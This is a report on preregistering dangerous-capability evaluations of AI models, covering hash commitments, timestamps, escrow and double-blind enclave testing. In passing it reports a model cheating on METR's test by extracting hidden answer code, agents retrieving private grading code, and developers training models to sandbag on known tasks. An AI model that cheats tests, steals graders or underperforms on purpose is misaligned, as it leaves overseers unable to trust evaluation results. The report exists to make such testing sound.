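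A new model may behave in a way that testers did not anticipate when they wrote the scoring rules. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, but the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours under its usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR discarded those attempts and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. If the rule had been registered, readers would have known which figure was the planned result, but that would not have made the figure a good measurement. A standing plan therefore needs a threshold at which testers declare the method invalid, such as cheating in more than a tenth of attempts.

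Testers can also lose all access to a model. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had tested them, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The US had reversed that request by 11 October, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). No plan can guarantee access, but if AISI had published a standing plan that covered Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, readers would have known that a test was due and could have asked why no result appeared.

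### An experiment with models that did not yet exist

A researcher studying a released model can easily cheat ordinary preregistration by running the whole experiment in private and registering the plan afterwards. To prevent this, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes that researchers finalize their procedure using existing models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model to appear.

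The study tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model judged whether people or AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available, so the share written by AI should be zero. In the other, the model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. The second day was lower in about half the pairs. A researcher who wanted to report that AI wrote many reviews, or that a diet worked, would hope for a higher share in each task.

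The researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some configurations changed the prompt, for example by suggesting that polished or generic wording might be a sign of AI. Others changed how random the answers were or gave the model ten items at once. They called a result misleading if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

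On 25 March 2026 the researchers registered the data, configurations, scoring and cut-offs. To be eligible, a model had to be a general-purpose conversational model from one of the same four companies, released after registration and available through OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models. Small and specialised versions were ineligible. Grok 4.20 came out six days after registration and became the confirmatory model. The researchers then tested five more eligible models as exploratory follow-ups.

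| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading results, out of all usable combinations of model and configuration | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| Of those, how many also misled on the next model | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| Configurations that misled on the last model before registration and again on Grok 4.20 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 6 |

A researcher who chose a configuration after seeing the results could have found a misleading one in each task for 11 of the 13 existing models that gave usable answers. If the researcher had to commit to that configuration and wait for the next model, it would have failed to produce a misleading result about 73% of the time in both tasks.

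The food diary result is less impressive than it looks because the cut-off is only 53%, which a model guessing at random would reach about 31% of the time. A conventional significance test would require 59%, according to the study, and only two of the 44 misleading results were that high. Many of the others may have been due to chance and would have disappeared in any repeat. Still, a configuration that had misled on one model was hardly more likely than any other to mislead on the next (27% against 24%), so the researcher gained almost nothing by searching for it. In the peer review task, the search was still somewhat useful (26% against 12%).

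The protocol still blocked at least 60% of misleading results when a more calculating researcher registered the configuration with the highest score, or the one that had misled on the most models so far. When all the models came from one company, it blocked at least half, though those samples were small. The protocol also did not hide real effects. When the researchers built a true difference into the food data, a test on the next model detected it about as often as a repeat test on the same model did.

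Waiting for a better model would not have been enough, since four of the six later models still gave a misleading result under at least one configuration. The wait for the next eligible model would also have been short, with a median of about ten days for someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026.

### Why danger tests are harder

The study uses the model as a measuring instrument, and the reviews stay the same whichever model reads them. In a dangerous capability assessment, testers measure the model itself, so a higher score for Heron's successor may mean either that the first result was wrong or that the successor is more capable.

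The study's protection also depends on quirks that do not carry over from one model to the next. But a weak test setup is usually weak for later models too, so it may understate the capabilities of every model the plan covers. A fixed prompt is therefore reasonable for labelling reviews, but a standing plan for danger tests should fix only the rules of the search, as Heron's plan does.

A developer registering a plan may also know much more about its next model than the researchers knew about Grok 4.20, which they had no access to when they registered. The developer may already have tested early versions. Its plan should count as fully registered in advance only for models whose training begins after the registration date.

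### A standing plan for Heron's successors

| Part of the plan | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Eligible models | Every model or update with new weights that the developer will release or use widely inside the company |
| What testers may change | Prompts, tools and other software around the model; the token budget may rise but not fall |
| What they may not change | The way they draw networks, the scoring, and the cut-offs of 8 and 3 out of 40 |
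| Replacement of tasks | At least 20 of the 40 networks are new for each model; a harder pool replaces the old one once a model takes over 30 of 40 |
| Amendment for each model | One page, filed before the final run |

The eligibility rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply. The next-LLM study recommends specifying model families, setting measurable conditions such as a minimum benchmark score, and saying what happens when a new family appears. Its own rule excluded models labelled "mini" or "lite", which is harmless when the researcher doesn't choose the models' names, but a developer could avoid a test under such a rule by renaming its model.

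The study also dropped any model that gave too many unusable answers and moved on to the next. Dangerous capability assessments can't do that, because a model that refused most of the tasks would not be assessed. Testers should record the result as inconclusive and try again with a version of the model that does not refuse.

Minor updates may need only a small test. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access might be enough for a minor update, but the plan must define "minor" without relying on the developer's description. For example, Heron's testers could try each updated model on ten networks and require the full test if it takes over more of them than the previous version did.

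Tasks that have become too easy need replacing on a schedule, and the plan should require testers to run the old and new tasks together at least once. SecureBio did this with its virology test and a revised version that is harder to pass by shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both, which suggests that the revision did not make the test much harder or easier for that model. If Heron's testers adopt a harder pool of networks, they should also register new cut-offs before any eligible model takes the test.

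A new kind of test can be exploratory for one model and enter the plan for the next. Turner notes that OpenAI introduced EUREKA-Bench, which tests whether a model can develop new methods in computational biology, with GPT-6.2 and described it as exploratory. OpenAI could use that first score to help justify a provisional cut-off, then register the test as confirmatory for the next model.

The amendment for each model would give the exact version, the date of access, any changed settings, the replaced tasks and the highest score already seen. Developers sometimes report on a new model by adding to an earlier document, as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Terra in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Unlike that addendum, which came after the tests, an amendment to a plan has to come before them.

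### Training toward a known plan

A public standing plan gives the developer time to prepare for it. A developer that wants a low score could train its next model to fail on the listed networks but still be able to break into others.

Testers can respond by changing the tasks but keeping the rules for choosing them. Suppose Heron's successor can take control of 30% of ordinary networks, but its developer has trained it to fail on all 40 from the previous test. If the testers reuse those 40, it scores zero and they rule out the capability. If they replace all 40 with new ones drawn by the same rule, its chance of scoring 3 or fewer is below 0.1%, assuming the attempts are independent.

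Replacing only half the networks would still help. The model would fail on the 20 old networks and take over an average of 6 of the new ones. It would most likely score between 4 and 7, which under Heron's decision rule leads to stricter safeguards and a second test, and it would have about an 11% chance of scoring 3 or fewer. The pattern would also look suspicious, because if the old and new networks were equally hard, all 6 successes would fall among the new ones only about 1% of the time.

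This defence fails if the developer writes the new tasks itself or learns them early, so someone else has to write them and keep them secret until the test. The developer could also train the model to fail at the whole class of task, including tasks on networks it has never seen. That would be welcome if the model had really lost the ability. To check, the plan can require testers to train the model a little more on hacking tasks and see whether the ability quickly returns.

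## Proving that a secret plan existed before the test

Heron's testers want to keep their 40 networks secret until the test, but readers cannot check a plan they have never seen. The testers can make a sealed registration, in which the plan's existence and date are public but its contents stay secret. The usual method is a hash commitment, in which the testers publish a short code computed from the plan. When they later disclose the plan, anyone can recompute the code and check whether it matches.

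### Why testers keep plans secret

An attacker may learn from a detailed plan. Publishing a plan for a hacking test can create an immediate danger, because some tasks involve software flaws that nobody has fixed. When Anthropic described the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, it said that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, and it withheld the details of those. In biology, a list of tasks can reveal which steps experts consider hardest, and a grading guide can reveal how to do them correctly.

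Developers train models on text from the web, so publishing a plan may also expose a later model to the tasks and answers before its test. Its score would then be hard to interpret, like Astra's on ExploitBench. Reuel and colleagues group contamination with gaming and a model's awareness of being tested, among the issues to address before a run.

Plans can contain commercial information too. Competitors who read a plan filed two months before a launch would learn that a new model exists, roughly when it will appear and what its developer thinks it may be able to do.

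These reasons for secrecy expire at different times. A flaw is of little use to attackers once most users have installed the fix, and a model's name stops being secret on launch day. Tasks have to stay hidden for as long as testers want to reuse them, and some biological details may never be safe to publish. Testers should therefore state in the public part of a sealed registration when they expect to open each field, and to whom.

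### Which parts can be public

Most of a plan needs no secrecy.

| Part of the plan | Before the test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and responsible people | Public | Readers need to know whom to ask, and when to expect a result |
| Model and version | Public, or a code name until launch | The name may be a trade secret for a few weeks |
| Analysis, number of tasks and attempts, treatment of refusals | Public | These describe statistics and bookkeeping |
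| Thresholds and decision rule | Usually public | Testers may seal them if a developer could train a model to score just below them |
| Elicitation | Budget public, the best prompts and tools sealed | Methods that bring out a dangerous ability would also help an attacker |
| Threat | Broad description public, detailed scenario sealed | The detail may show an attacker which route experts fear most |
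| Tasks and grading guides | Sealed | They may be hazardous, and a model could learn the answers |

The default should be to publish each field of the plan unless the testers give a written reason for sealing it. Sealing everything would be simpler, but then no outside expert could object to a bad decision rule before the test, and a developer could use a real hazard in the tasks as an excuse to hide an awkward threshold. The testers should word the public fields carefully, since even a task's title can reveal too much.

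### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length. One widely used function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one. In an example from falsify, a free tool for registering AI tests, changing a threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 turns a code that begins 9cb2a71b into one that begins 77559d46.

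Heron's testers would proceed as follows:

1. They write the plan in a standard file format, so that every computer produces exactly the same file from it.
2. They add a secret random value of 128 bits.
3. They compute the hash of the whole file and publish the code.
4. They have an independent service record the code and the time.
5. They run the test, and keep the file and its random value somewhere safe.
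6. They later disclose the file, either publicly or to an inspector, who computes its hash, checks it against the published code, and compares the plan with the report.

The commitment must be *hiding*, meaning that nobody can work out the plan from the published code, and *binding*, meaning that the testers cannot later produce a different plan that gives the same code.

Binding depends on the hash function and the length of the code. Testers could cheat by finding two plans with the same code before publishing anything, such as one with a cut-off of 8 networks and one with a cut-off of 12, and later revealing whichever suited the result. To find such a pair, they could keep making trivial changes to both plans, such as adding spaces, until two codes matched. This would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts with a 256-bit code, which is far beyond any computer. With a code shortened to 64 bits, it would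 take about 2³², or four billion, which an ordinary computer could manage within hours. Testers should therefore publish the full code, even though a short one is easier to print.

### Why the plan needs a random value

A hash doesn't hide contents that are easy to guess. Suppose the testers publish their whole plan except for a threshold in whole percentages, and publish a hash of that number without adding a random value. Anyone can hash all 101 possible thresholds, from 0% to 100%, and see which one matches, even if the hash function has no flaws.

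Hiding a few more fields barely helps. If there could be up to 500 tasks and up to 20 attempts, there are only 10,000 combinations, and a laptop can try them all in seconds.

*Komitments*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, illustrates the problem with a spy story. Bob has discovered that Konrad is an enemy agent. After Konrad's arrest, he wants to be able to prove to Alice that he already knew, without revealing anything beforehand. If Bob gives her only the hash of a sentence naming Konrad, Alice can try likely sentences until one matches. The post recommends adding 128 random bits to the sentence before hashing it. Namecoin's *Deterministic Salts* (2020) describes the same precaution for people buying internet names, who add a random string, or "salt", so that a rival can't discover the name by trying words from a dictionary.

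With the random value included, somebody guessing the threshold would have to try each of the 101 possible numbers with each of 2¹²⁸ random values. At a trillion guesses a second, that would take about 10²¹ years. The value must be random, not a date or a project name. If the testers lose it, they can no longer open their commitment.

The random value also needs its own field in the file. If the testers write the random digits directly after the cut-off, and neither has a fixed length, they could later claim a different cut-off. For example, 157 could mean a cut-off of 1 followed by the random digits 57, or a cut-off of 15 followed by the random digit 7. A standard format prevents this by labelling each field.

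### Opening one part and keeping the rest sealed

If the testers compute a single code for the whole file, they cannot prove what the threshold was without also disclosing the tasks. To avoid this, they can hash each field separately, with a different random value for each. They then join the codes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat with the results until only one code remains. They need to publish only this last code, which is the root of a structure called a Merkle tree.

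In a plan with eight fields, the testers can open the threshold by disclosing it along with its random value and three codes. The codes are for the neighbouring field, the next pair of fields, and the other half of the tree. A reader combines them in order and checks that the result matches the published root. The other seven fields stay sealed. Each field needs its own random value because opening one field reveals its neighbour's code, and a neighbour with only 101 possible values would otherwise be easy to guess from that code.

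Testers can also put individual tasks into the tree. Suppose an inspector suspects that Heron's testers replaced some of the 40 registered networks with ones they knew Heron would fail to enter. The inspector randomly picks five of the networks used in the test and asks the testers to prove that each was in the tree, while the other 35 stay secret. If the testers had replaced ten networks, the inspector would have a 78% chance of picking at least one replacement.

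A tree can also hide how many items it contains. TLSNotary's *Commitments*, which documents software for proving what a website sent, describes this as an advantage because it protects the user's privacy. In a danger test it would be a fault, because testers could seal 60 tasks and report only the 40 on which the model did worst. The public part of the plan should therefore state the number of sealed tasks.

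### A date that outsiders can trust

A hash on the testers' own website doesn't prove when they made it. Anthropic (2026) runs one of the largest working examples, a ledger of commitments to security flaws that its models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 the ledger had 7,349 entries. At first, an entry shows only a hash and a date. Once Anthropic has told the software's maintainers about the flaw, the entry also shows the flaw's severity and discovery date. The project's name and the type of flaw appear only when the confidentiality period ends. If Anthropic withdraws a commitment, the hash stays on the page, marked as withdrawn.

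Testers could copy this staged release for sealed plans, but they would need a better source for the dates. Anthropic takes the commitment date from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Outsiders can rely only on the date of a saved copy of the page. This arrangement is adequate for tracking software repairs, but a preregistration has to show that the plan existed before the test.

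A timestamp authority provides an independent date. Under the internet standard RFC 3161, the testers send the authority their code, and it returns a signed statement of the code and the time. The authority never sees the plan. Readers have to trust that it keeps an accurate clock, that it would not help a client backdate a plan, and that nobody has stolen its signing key.

Append-only public logs reduce that reliance on one organisation. Rekor, a log run by the open-source project Sigstore, arranges its entries in a hash tree and regularly publishes a signed copy of the root. If the operator altered or deleted an old entry, the log would no longer match the roots that other people had saved. To prove that an entry is in the log, a user needs only the hashes that link it to the root. The falsify documentation shows a receipt for entry 76,716,892, and a proof in a log of that size takes about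 27 hashes. For this protection to work, somebody must save old roots and check the log against them.

*Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, uses the Bitcoin ledger instead. In its example, an AI laboratory registers a model's weights, and regulators need to know that it did so before a safety evaluation became public. A service therefore places a hash of the registration in a Bitcoin block. Thousands of computers hold copies of the ledger, so regulators can check the entry without relying on the laboratory or the service. The times on Bitcoin blocks can be wrong by an hour or more, but this rarely matters when the test is a week away. Testers can also combine several of these methods with little extra effort.

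All these records prove only that a file existed by a certain time. *Proof of Process* (2026), another draft, notes that an RFC 3161 timestamp does not show how a document developed. Testers who amend their plan should therefore commit to every version and include the previous version's code in each new one, so that nobody can remove a version from the middle without being noticed.

Developers may also need to prove when a sealed plan was made after the cryptography used to date it has weakened. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described no immediate threat to the public and did not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand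 attacks by quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency had already advised operators of national security systems to adopt such methods faster and to make sure they could change algorithms easily.

If attackers break the signature method behind a timestamp, they can forge a receipt with an old date, and genuine receipts become much weaker evidence. Testers who must keep a plan sealed for ten years should get a new timestamp, signed with a stronger method, before the old method fails. Copies of a public log that people saved before the break would still be good evidence, since they do not depend on the signature alone.

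### PRML as a working example

PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest), released in 2026, is an open format for committing to an AI test. Its developer also counted decision rules in Singapore's case studies. The falsify tool writes plans in this format, computes their hashes and checks them after the test. Users can publish the whole plan or, in sealed mode, only the hash and its timestamps.

A plan has nine required fields. *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML*, an article by PRML's developer, gives an example for a model that predicts loan defaults.

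| Field | In the example | In a plan for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the format | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Claim ID | A unique identifier | Another unique identifier |
| Date created | 1 May 2026 | 1 March |
| Metric | AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks risky cases above safe ones | Networks taken over |
| Comparator | At least | At least |
| Threshold | 0.85 | 8 |
| Dataset | Name and hash of the loan data | Name and hash of the 40 networks |
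| Seed | 314159 | The number that fixes the software's random choices |
| Producer | The developer's company | The testing team |

The format is strict because small differences in how a plan is stored change its hash. Two computers may store the same plan with its fields in a different order or write 0.85 as 0.850, and either difference would make an honest tester appear to have cheated. The developer wrote the software in four programming languages, and each of the last three versions exposed a different fault in the specification. All four now produce identical hashes for a set of 21 sample plans.

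PRML was designed for ordinary performance claims, and a dangerous capability assessment would need more. Its nine fields do not include the model under test, the number of attempts or anything about elicitation. falsify-inspect's *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* describes an add-on for AISI's testing software Inspect that records the model version and sample size, and checks the log of a run against the earlier commitment. A PRML plan also has only one threshold, so Heron's testers would need two plans to register both of their cut-offs. PRML's developer has so far only listed trees of claims as a possible future feature.

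The format cannot ensure that a field contains anything useful. The dataset hash in the loan example is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. The developer presumably used it as a placeholder, but a tester could do the same in a real plan and commit to no data. None of the nine fields is a secret random value. A claim ID can serve as one if the software generates it randomly and the testers keep it private, but teams should check this before relying on the sealed mode.

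PRML has not had an outside security review. In *Independent cryptographic review of PRML*, the developer asks for $6,000 to pay for one. Of that, $1,500 would go to testing the binding property, which means that a sealed commitment cannot be opened as two different plans. Because no outsider has reviewed this property, the sealed mode is not yet a safe basis for a high-stakes assessment. The developer also wrote all four versions of the software, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had written them. The developer describes adoption as the larger problem.

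The project has already used this format to test SynthID-Text, a method for marking AI-written text so that software can detect it. On 11 October 2026, before the main run, the project fixed and timestamped six pass marks. Of the 12 outcomes it later reported, eight met the marks and four did not, and readers can see the four failures next to the marks.

Anyone checking a preregistered test has to take the order of events partly on trust. In the summer of 2026, the developer of falsify said the main technical gap in PRML was the missing link between a plan and the run that followed it. The tool has since gained a command for recording that link, but it still warns that a receipt does not show that the run happened after the timestamp, or that the reported result is true.

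### Whether the plan really came first

Researchers can fix much of a test plan in advance without any special tool, but this safeguard can fail, as a study of physics reasoning shows. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave three frontier models everyday descriptions of worlds with unfamiliar laws and asked them to work out the rules and predict what would happen next. Before collecting data, Zhang fixed the prompts, the predictions, the pass criteria and the judging scripts. The plan also required a person to review disputed cases if disagreement between two AI judges exceeded 25%.

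In the hardest world, every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second. The models almost always predicted the right direction of change but often got the size wrong. Zhang's locked criteria required a number within a stated range, and none of the 15 trials passed. A researcher free to choose the criterion afterwards could have counted the right direction as a success and reported a much better result.

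Zhang wrote the SHA-256 code at the top of each plan and marked the version in git, a system that records the history of files. An automatic check rejects any change that makes the file differ from its code. But somebody who changed both the plan and the code would pass the check, so the protection depends on the git history. The owner of a git project can set false dates and rewrite the history before anyone else has a copy. Zhang calls the registration "irreversible" but describes no independent timestamp, which would have been easy to add. If Zhang finds a flaw in a plan, the rule is to issue a new version with its own code and leave the old one in place.

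Lu (2026), in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, also relied on git and acknowledges its limits: "The timestamp is a record, not a gate". Lu had designed an automatic check to block publication of any paper without an earlier plan, but then discovered that nobody had connected it to the system. Two of the plan files have the date 14 May 2026 in their names, and both experiments had finished by about 21:55 that evening, so a registry that recorded only the day could not have shown whether the plans or the experiments came first.

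Lu's project also shows that a plan can be wrong even if it was written early and never changed. One registered check passed, with a correlation of 0.523 between two measurements. Lu later found that most of the text positions used for one measurement were padding, meaningless filler at the end of the text. Without the padding, the correlation fell to 0.047. A hash of the plan would still have matched, because matching hashes show only that the plan is unchanged, not that its analysis is sound.

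A timestamp shows that the plan existed by a certain date, but not that the test came later. To show that as well, testers can make the test depend on something that did not exist when they registered the plan, such as the public random numbers from NIST that Hong and colleagues used. Heron's testers could commit to their pool of 70 networks and a rule for drawing 40 of them using a number that NIST would publish the next day.

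If the testers had secretly tried Heron on all 70 networks beforehand and it had entered ten, they could register 40 of the 60 it had failed to enter and expect a score close to zero. If the 40 were instead drawn at random from all 70, they should expect Heron to enter about six. The draw would not expose the secret rehearsal, and the testers could still use its results to set convenient cut-offs or choose weaker tools. A hash also doesn't prevent them from sealing several plans and opening only the one that suits them.

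## Who holds secret plans, and what hidden registries conceal

If Heron's testers publish only a hash of their plan, nobody else can disclose the plan itself. To prevent this, they can place the plan in escrow, which means depositing it with a third party that can later open or check it.

### Possible holders

| Holder | Who can open the plan | Who can compare it with the result | What could go wrong |
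|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Only the developer | Nobody outside the company until it opens the plan | It can leave the plan closed, and hackers may find the plan alongside the model |
| Outside evaluator | The evaluator, within the terms of its contract | The evaluator, which may be checking its own work | The developer can threaten its access to later models; a small team may have weak security |
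| Government institute | Its staff, and perhaps other officials | Staff with the right expertise | Politicians may put pressure on it, and a large store of plans attracts spies |
| Independent escrow body | Its staff, on conditions agreed at deposit | Specialists it hires | It may depend on industry money, and it is also a target for hackers |
| Sealed computing system | Neither side alone | Software that both sides approved | The chip or software may have a flaw, or its operator may be dishonest |

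A developer that holds its own plan can prove the plan's date, but little else. An evaluator knows the subject well but depends on the developer. For example, when METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could review and edit the summary. A contract could reduce this problem by letting the evaluator publish whether the test followed the plan without the developer's permission.

A government institute depends less on developers, but it answers to politicians. In 2026 the White House briefly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI. AISI would still have had any plan it already held, but could have compared it only with the developer's own account of the test. Governments also keep their own secrets. That same year, the US administration refused to release information about its framework for testing AI models.

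An independent escrow body for danger tests would be new. The nearest existing model may be MLCommons, a non-profit that runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. It publishes 12,000 practice prompts and keeps another 12,000 private for the official test, according to its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* Its *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Amazon and Anthropic among the organisations whose staff have worked in the group behind the benchmark. Because developers can help to run such a body, it needs firm rules about who may see the secret material.

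Testers can also avoid relying on a single holder by encrypting the plan and dividing the key among an evaluator, an institute and an escrow body, so that any two of them can open it together. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of a leak, independent of the others. The chance of the plan leaking would be about 14% if all three had full copies, but about 0.7% with a divided key, because a thief would need two parts. The plan can also still be opened if one holder loses its part or refuses to cooperate. But two holders could still collude. *Is there a convenient way to make “sealed” predictions?*, an online discussion, mentions a related method that opens a text after a set time, and notes that it is vulnerable to collusion and bribery.

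### What a third party should attest

The STREAM standard (McCaslin and colleagues) lets developers withhold sensitive details, such as ways to get around safeguards or evidence of how thorough the elicitation was, if an independent body provides a statement instead. Developers can do this whenever they reasonably believe that publication would be against the public interest, so they decide what is sensitive.

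In one of their model answers, a developer withholds the details of 12 internal threat scenarios, and six US government biosecurity experts confirm its risk rating. This is useful, but experts can agree with a rating without checking whether the developer followed a plan. McCaslin and colleagues ask only for an attestation "relevant to this information". The holder of a sealed plan could state:

- when it received the plan, and whether testing had already begun
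- whether the plan matches the published hash
- whether the tasks, attempts and cut-offs in the final run match the plan, and how many departures it found
- whether it agrees that the sealed parts are hazardous
- who pays it, and whether the developer could edit the statement.

Without the comparison in the third item, the statement would show only that the holder has a document.

Some checks do not require the holder to read the secret. In *Hashmarks* (2023), experts write questions and answers on a hazardous subject, but give the auditor the answers only as hashes. Testers can hash a model's answer and see whether it matches. Anyone who stole the auditor's files would have to guess the answers, and the experts use a slow hash function so that each guess takes more computation. The method suits short, exact answers, but it can't grade a laboratory plan that two experts would word differently.

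*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a "commit-then-prove" scheme, in which someone commits to secret information and later proves statements about it without revealing the rest. Heron's testers could use it to prove that their sealed cut-off is no higher than 8, but not that their threat scenario is realistic, because that is a matter of judgment.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

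On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which neither the evaluator nor the developer could read the other's secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that usually either the evaluator sends its test prompts to the developer, which might later train on them, or the developer hands over the model, its most valuable property.

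The pilot used a secure enclave, a computing environment whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the company running the computer can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The enclave uses them to sign a hash of the software it is running, and outsiders can check the signature. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure:

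1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off, but gets no other special powers.
3. Each side obtains the signed hash and checks that the enclave is running the expected software.
4. If their code has to fit together, they can exchange mock versions to practise on.
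5. Each side uploads its secret material and code. It may black out parts of the code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
6. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves the run.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. It used prompts that MLCommons had held in reserve and never run on any model. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

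The non-profit OpenMined makes PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's replies, and the evaluators could not see the weights. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the replies to their prompts. Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot demonstrates the method but provides little information about the model. It went further than a 2024 trial by AISI and Anthropic, which had no real secrets to protect because it used an old public model and five rows of public data.

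Isaac and colleagues say that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the technical report is more cautious. Gemini relied on proprietary code that the partners could not fully inspect or restrict to approved functions, a limitation AVERI accepted. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they couldn't rebuild an identical copy to confirm what was running, because each build requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software.

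An enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. In the pilot, Google ran the cloud and owned the model, so the evaluators had to trust the company they were hiding their prompts from. Nothing suggests that Google read them, and the arrangement gives stronger protection than a contractual promise not to keep logs. A test on another company's cloud, with code that both sides could check, would require less trust.

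The method would also need adapting for dangerous capability assessments. Both sides must approve code before it runs, which would be slow when testers change their tools dozens of times. Heron's testers could do their elicitation on the 15 development networks as usual and use an enclave only for the final run. The pilot needed only one graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many connected chips. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing overhead below 5%, and consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck.

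An enclave is poorly suited to storing a plan for years, because the chip destroys its memory key when the enclave stops, but it could work well for checking one. The testers could upload the plan with the tasks, and software inside it could confirm that the plan matches its registered hash, run the test and report whether Heron crossed the cut-off. The pilot's technical report doesn't mention a registered plan.

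According to OpenAI, five AI agents retrieved private grading code from its research computers in July 2026. Sealed plans therefore also need protection from the model being tested.

### NIST's sequestered tests

In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see. NIST (2026) presents itself as a neutral third party. Other organisations supply the data and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency will protect the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that is not officially secret.

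The double-blind pilot was designed so that no organisation could read both the prompts and the model. Under AITE, NIST holds both, which makes a strange result easier to investigate but means a breach at NIST could expose both at once.

A registry of sealed plans could still copy two of AITE's rules. NIST's *AITE Overview* provides a test plan for each task and lists the number of trials and the scoring metric, so only the data stays hidden. NIST also posts every submitted system's results under the submitting organisation's name, so a developer can't enter five versions and publish only the most convenient score.

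AITE does not yet test for dangerous capabilities. Its three tests concern human genetic variants, emergencies shown in images, and quantum dots, which are tiny electronic devices. It began with results from a single model. Its planned security would not cover classified information, so someone else might need to hold the most hazardous biological plans.

### Sealing eight plans and opening one

Escrow does not help if testers can seal as many plans as they like. Suppose Heron's testers have three yes-or-no choices: whether to count refusals as failures, whether to count a success on any of five attempts, and whether to leave out networks with unusual software. These choices produce eight possible plans. The testers seal all eight on 1 March, run the test, and open only one that puts Heron below the threshold. The hash matches and the date is genuine, but the testers have still chosen their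 analysis after seeing the result.

Suppose Heron is dangerous and each plan has an 80% chance of showing it. If the eight results were independent, the chance that at least one plan would miss the danger would be 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. The actual chance would be lower, because the plans would use the same runs and their results would tend to agree. But the testers can easily add more choices, and ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 plans.

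People could play this trick before computers. One contributor to the online discussion of sealed predictions points out that somebody could write ten letters with different predictions and burn the ones that turn out wrong. Even a public log with millions of entries would not expose the testers, because nothing in it would connect the other seven hashes to Heron.

Testers can also keep a plan sealed forever if the results are unfavourable. Suppose they seal a plan, Heron takes over 11 networks, and the developer publishes only a hacking quiz on which Heron did poorly. Readers who don't know the sealed plan exists won't ask to see it. The preregistration site AsPredicted lets researchers keep a plan private forever if they never publish the study. Data Colada, a blog whose writers include one of the site's designers, explains that the site is meant to prevent selective analysis, not to reveal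 unpublished studies. That is reasonable for a psychology paper, whose readers can ask to see its plan, but in a dangerous capability assessment the unpublished result may matter most.

### A public index of secret plans

The remedy is to let outsiders count the plans without reading them. A registry would give each assessment a single number and accept one plan under that number, with any later changes filed as amendments. A public index would list every entry, and developers would cite the numbers in their system cards. In an invented example, part of the index might look like this:

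| Entry | Subject | Registered | Opening or review due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | Heron, hacking | 1 March | 1 September | Open; result published |
| 113 | Heron, hacking | 1 March | 1 September | Sealed and overdue; no reason given |
| 114 | Heron, biology | 4 March | 4 March next year | Tasks sealed as hazardous; result published |
| 115 | Heron, AI research | 9 March | 9 September | Withdrawn before testing; reason published |

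Readers would want to know about entry 113. The developer might have filed it by mistake, but it would have to say so.

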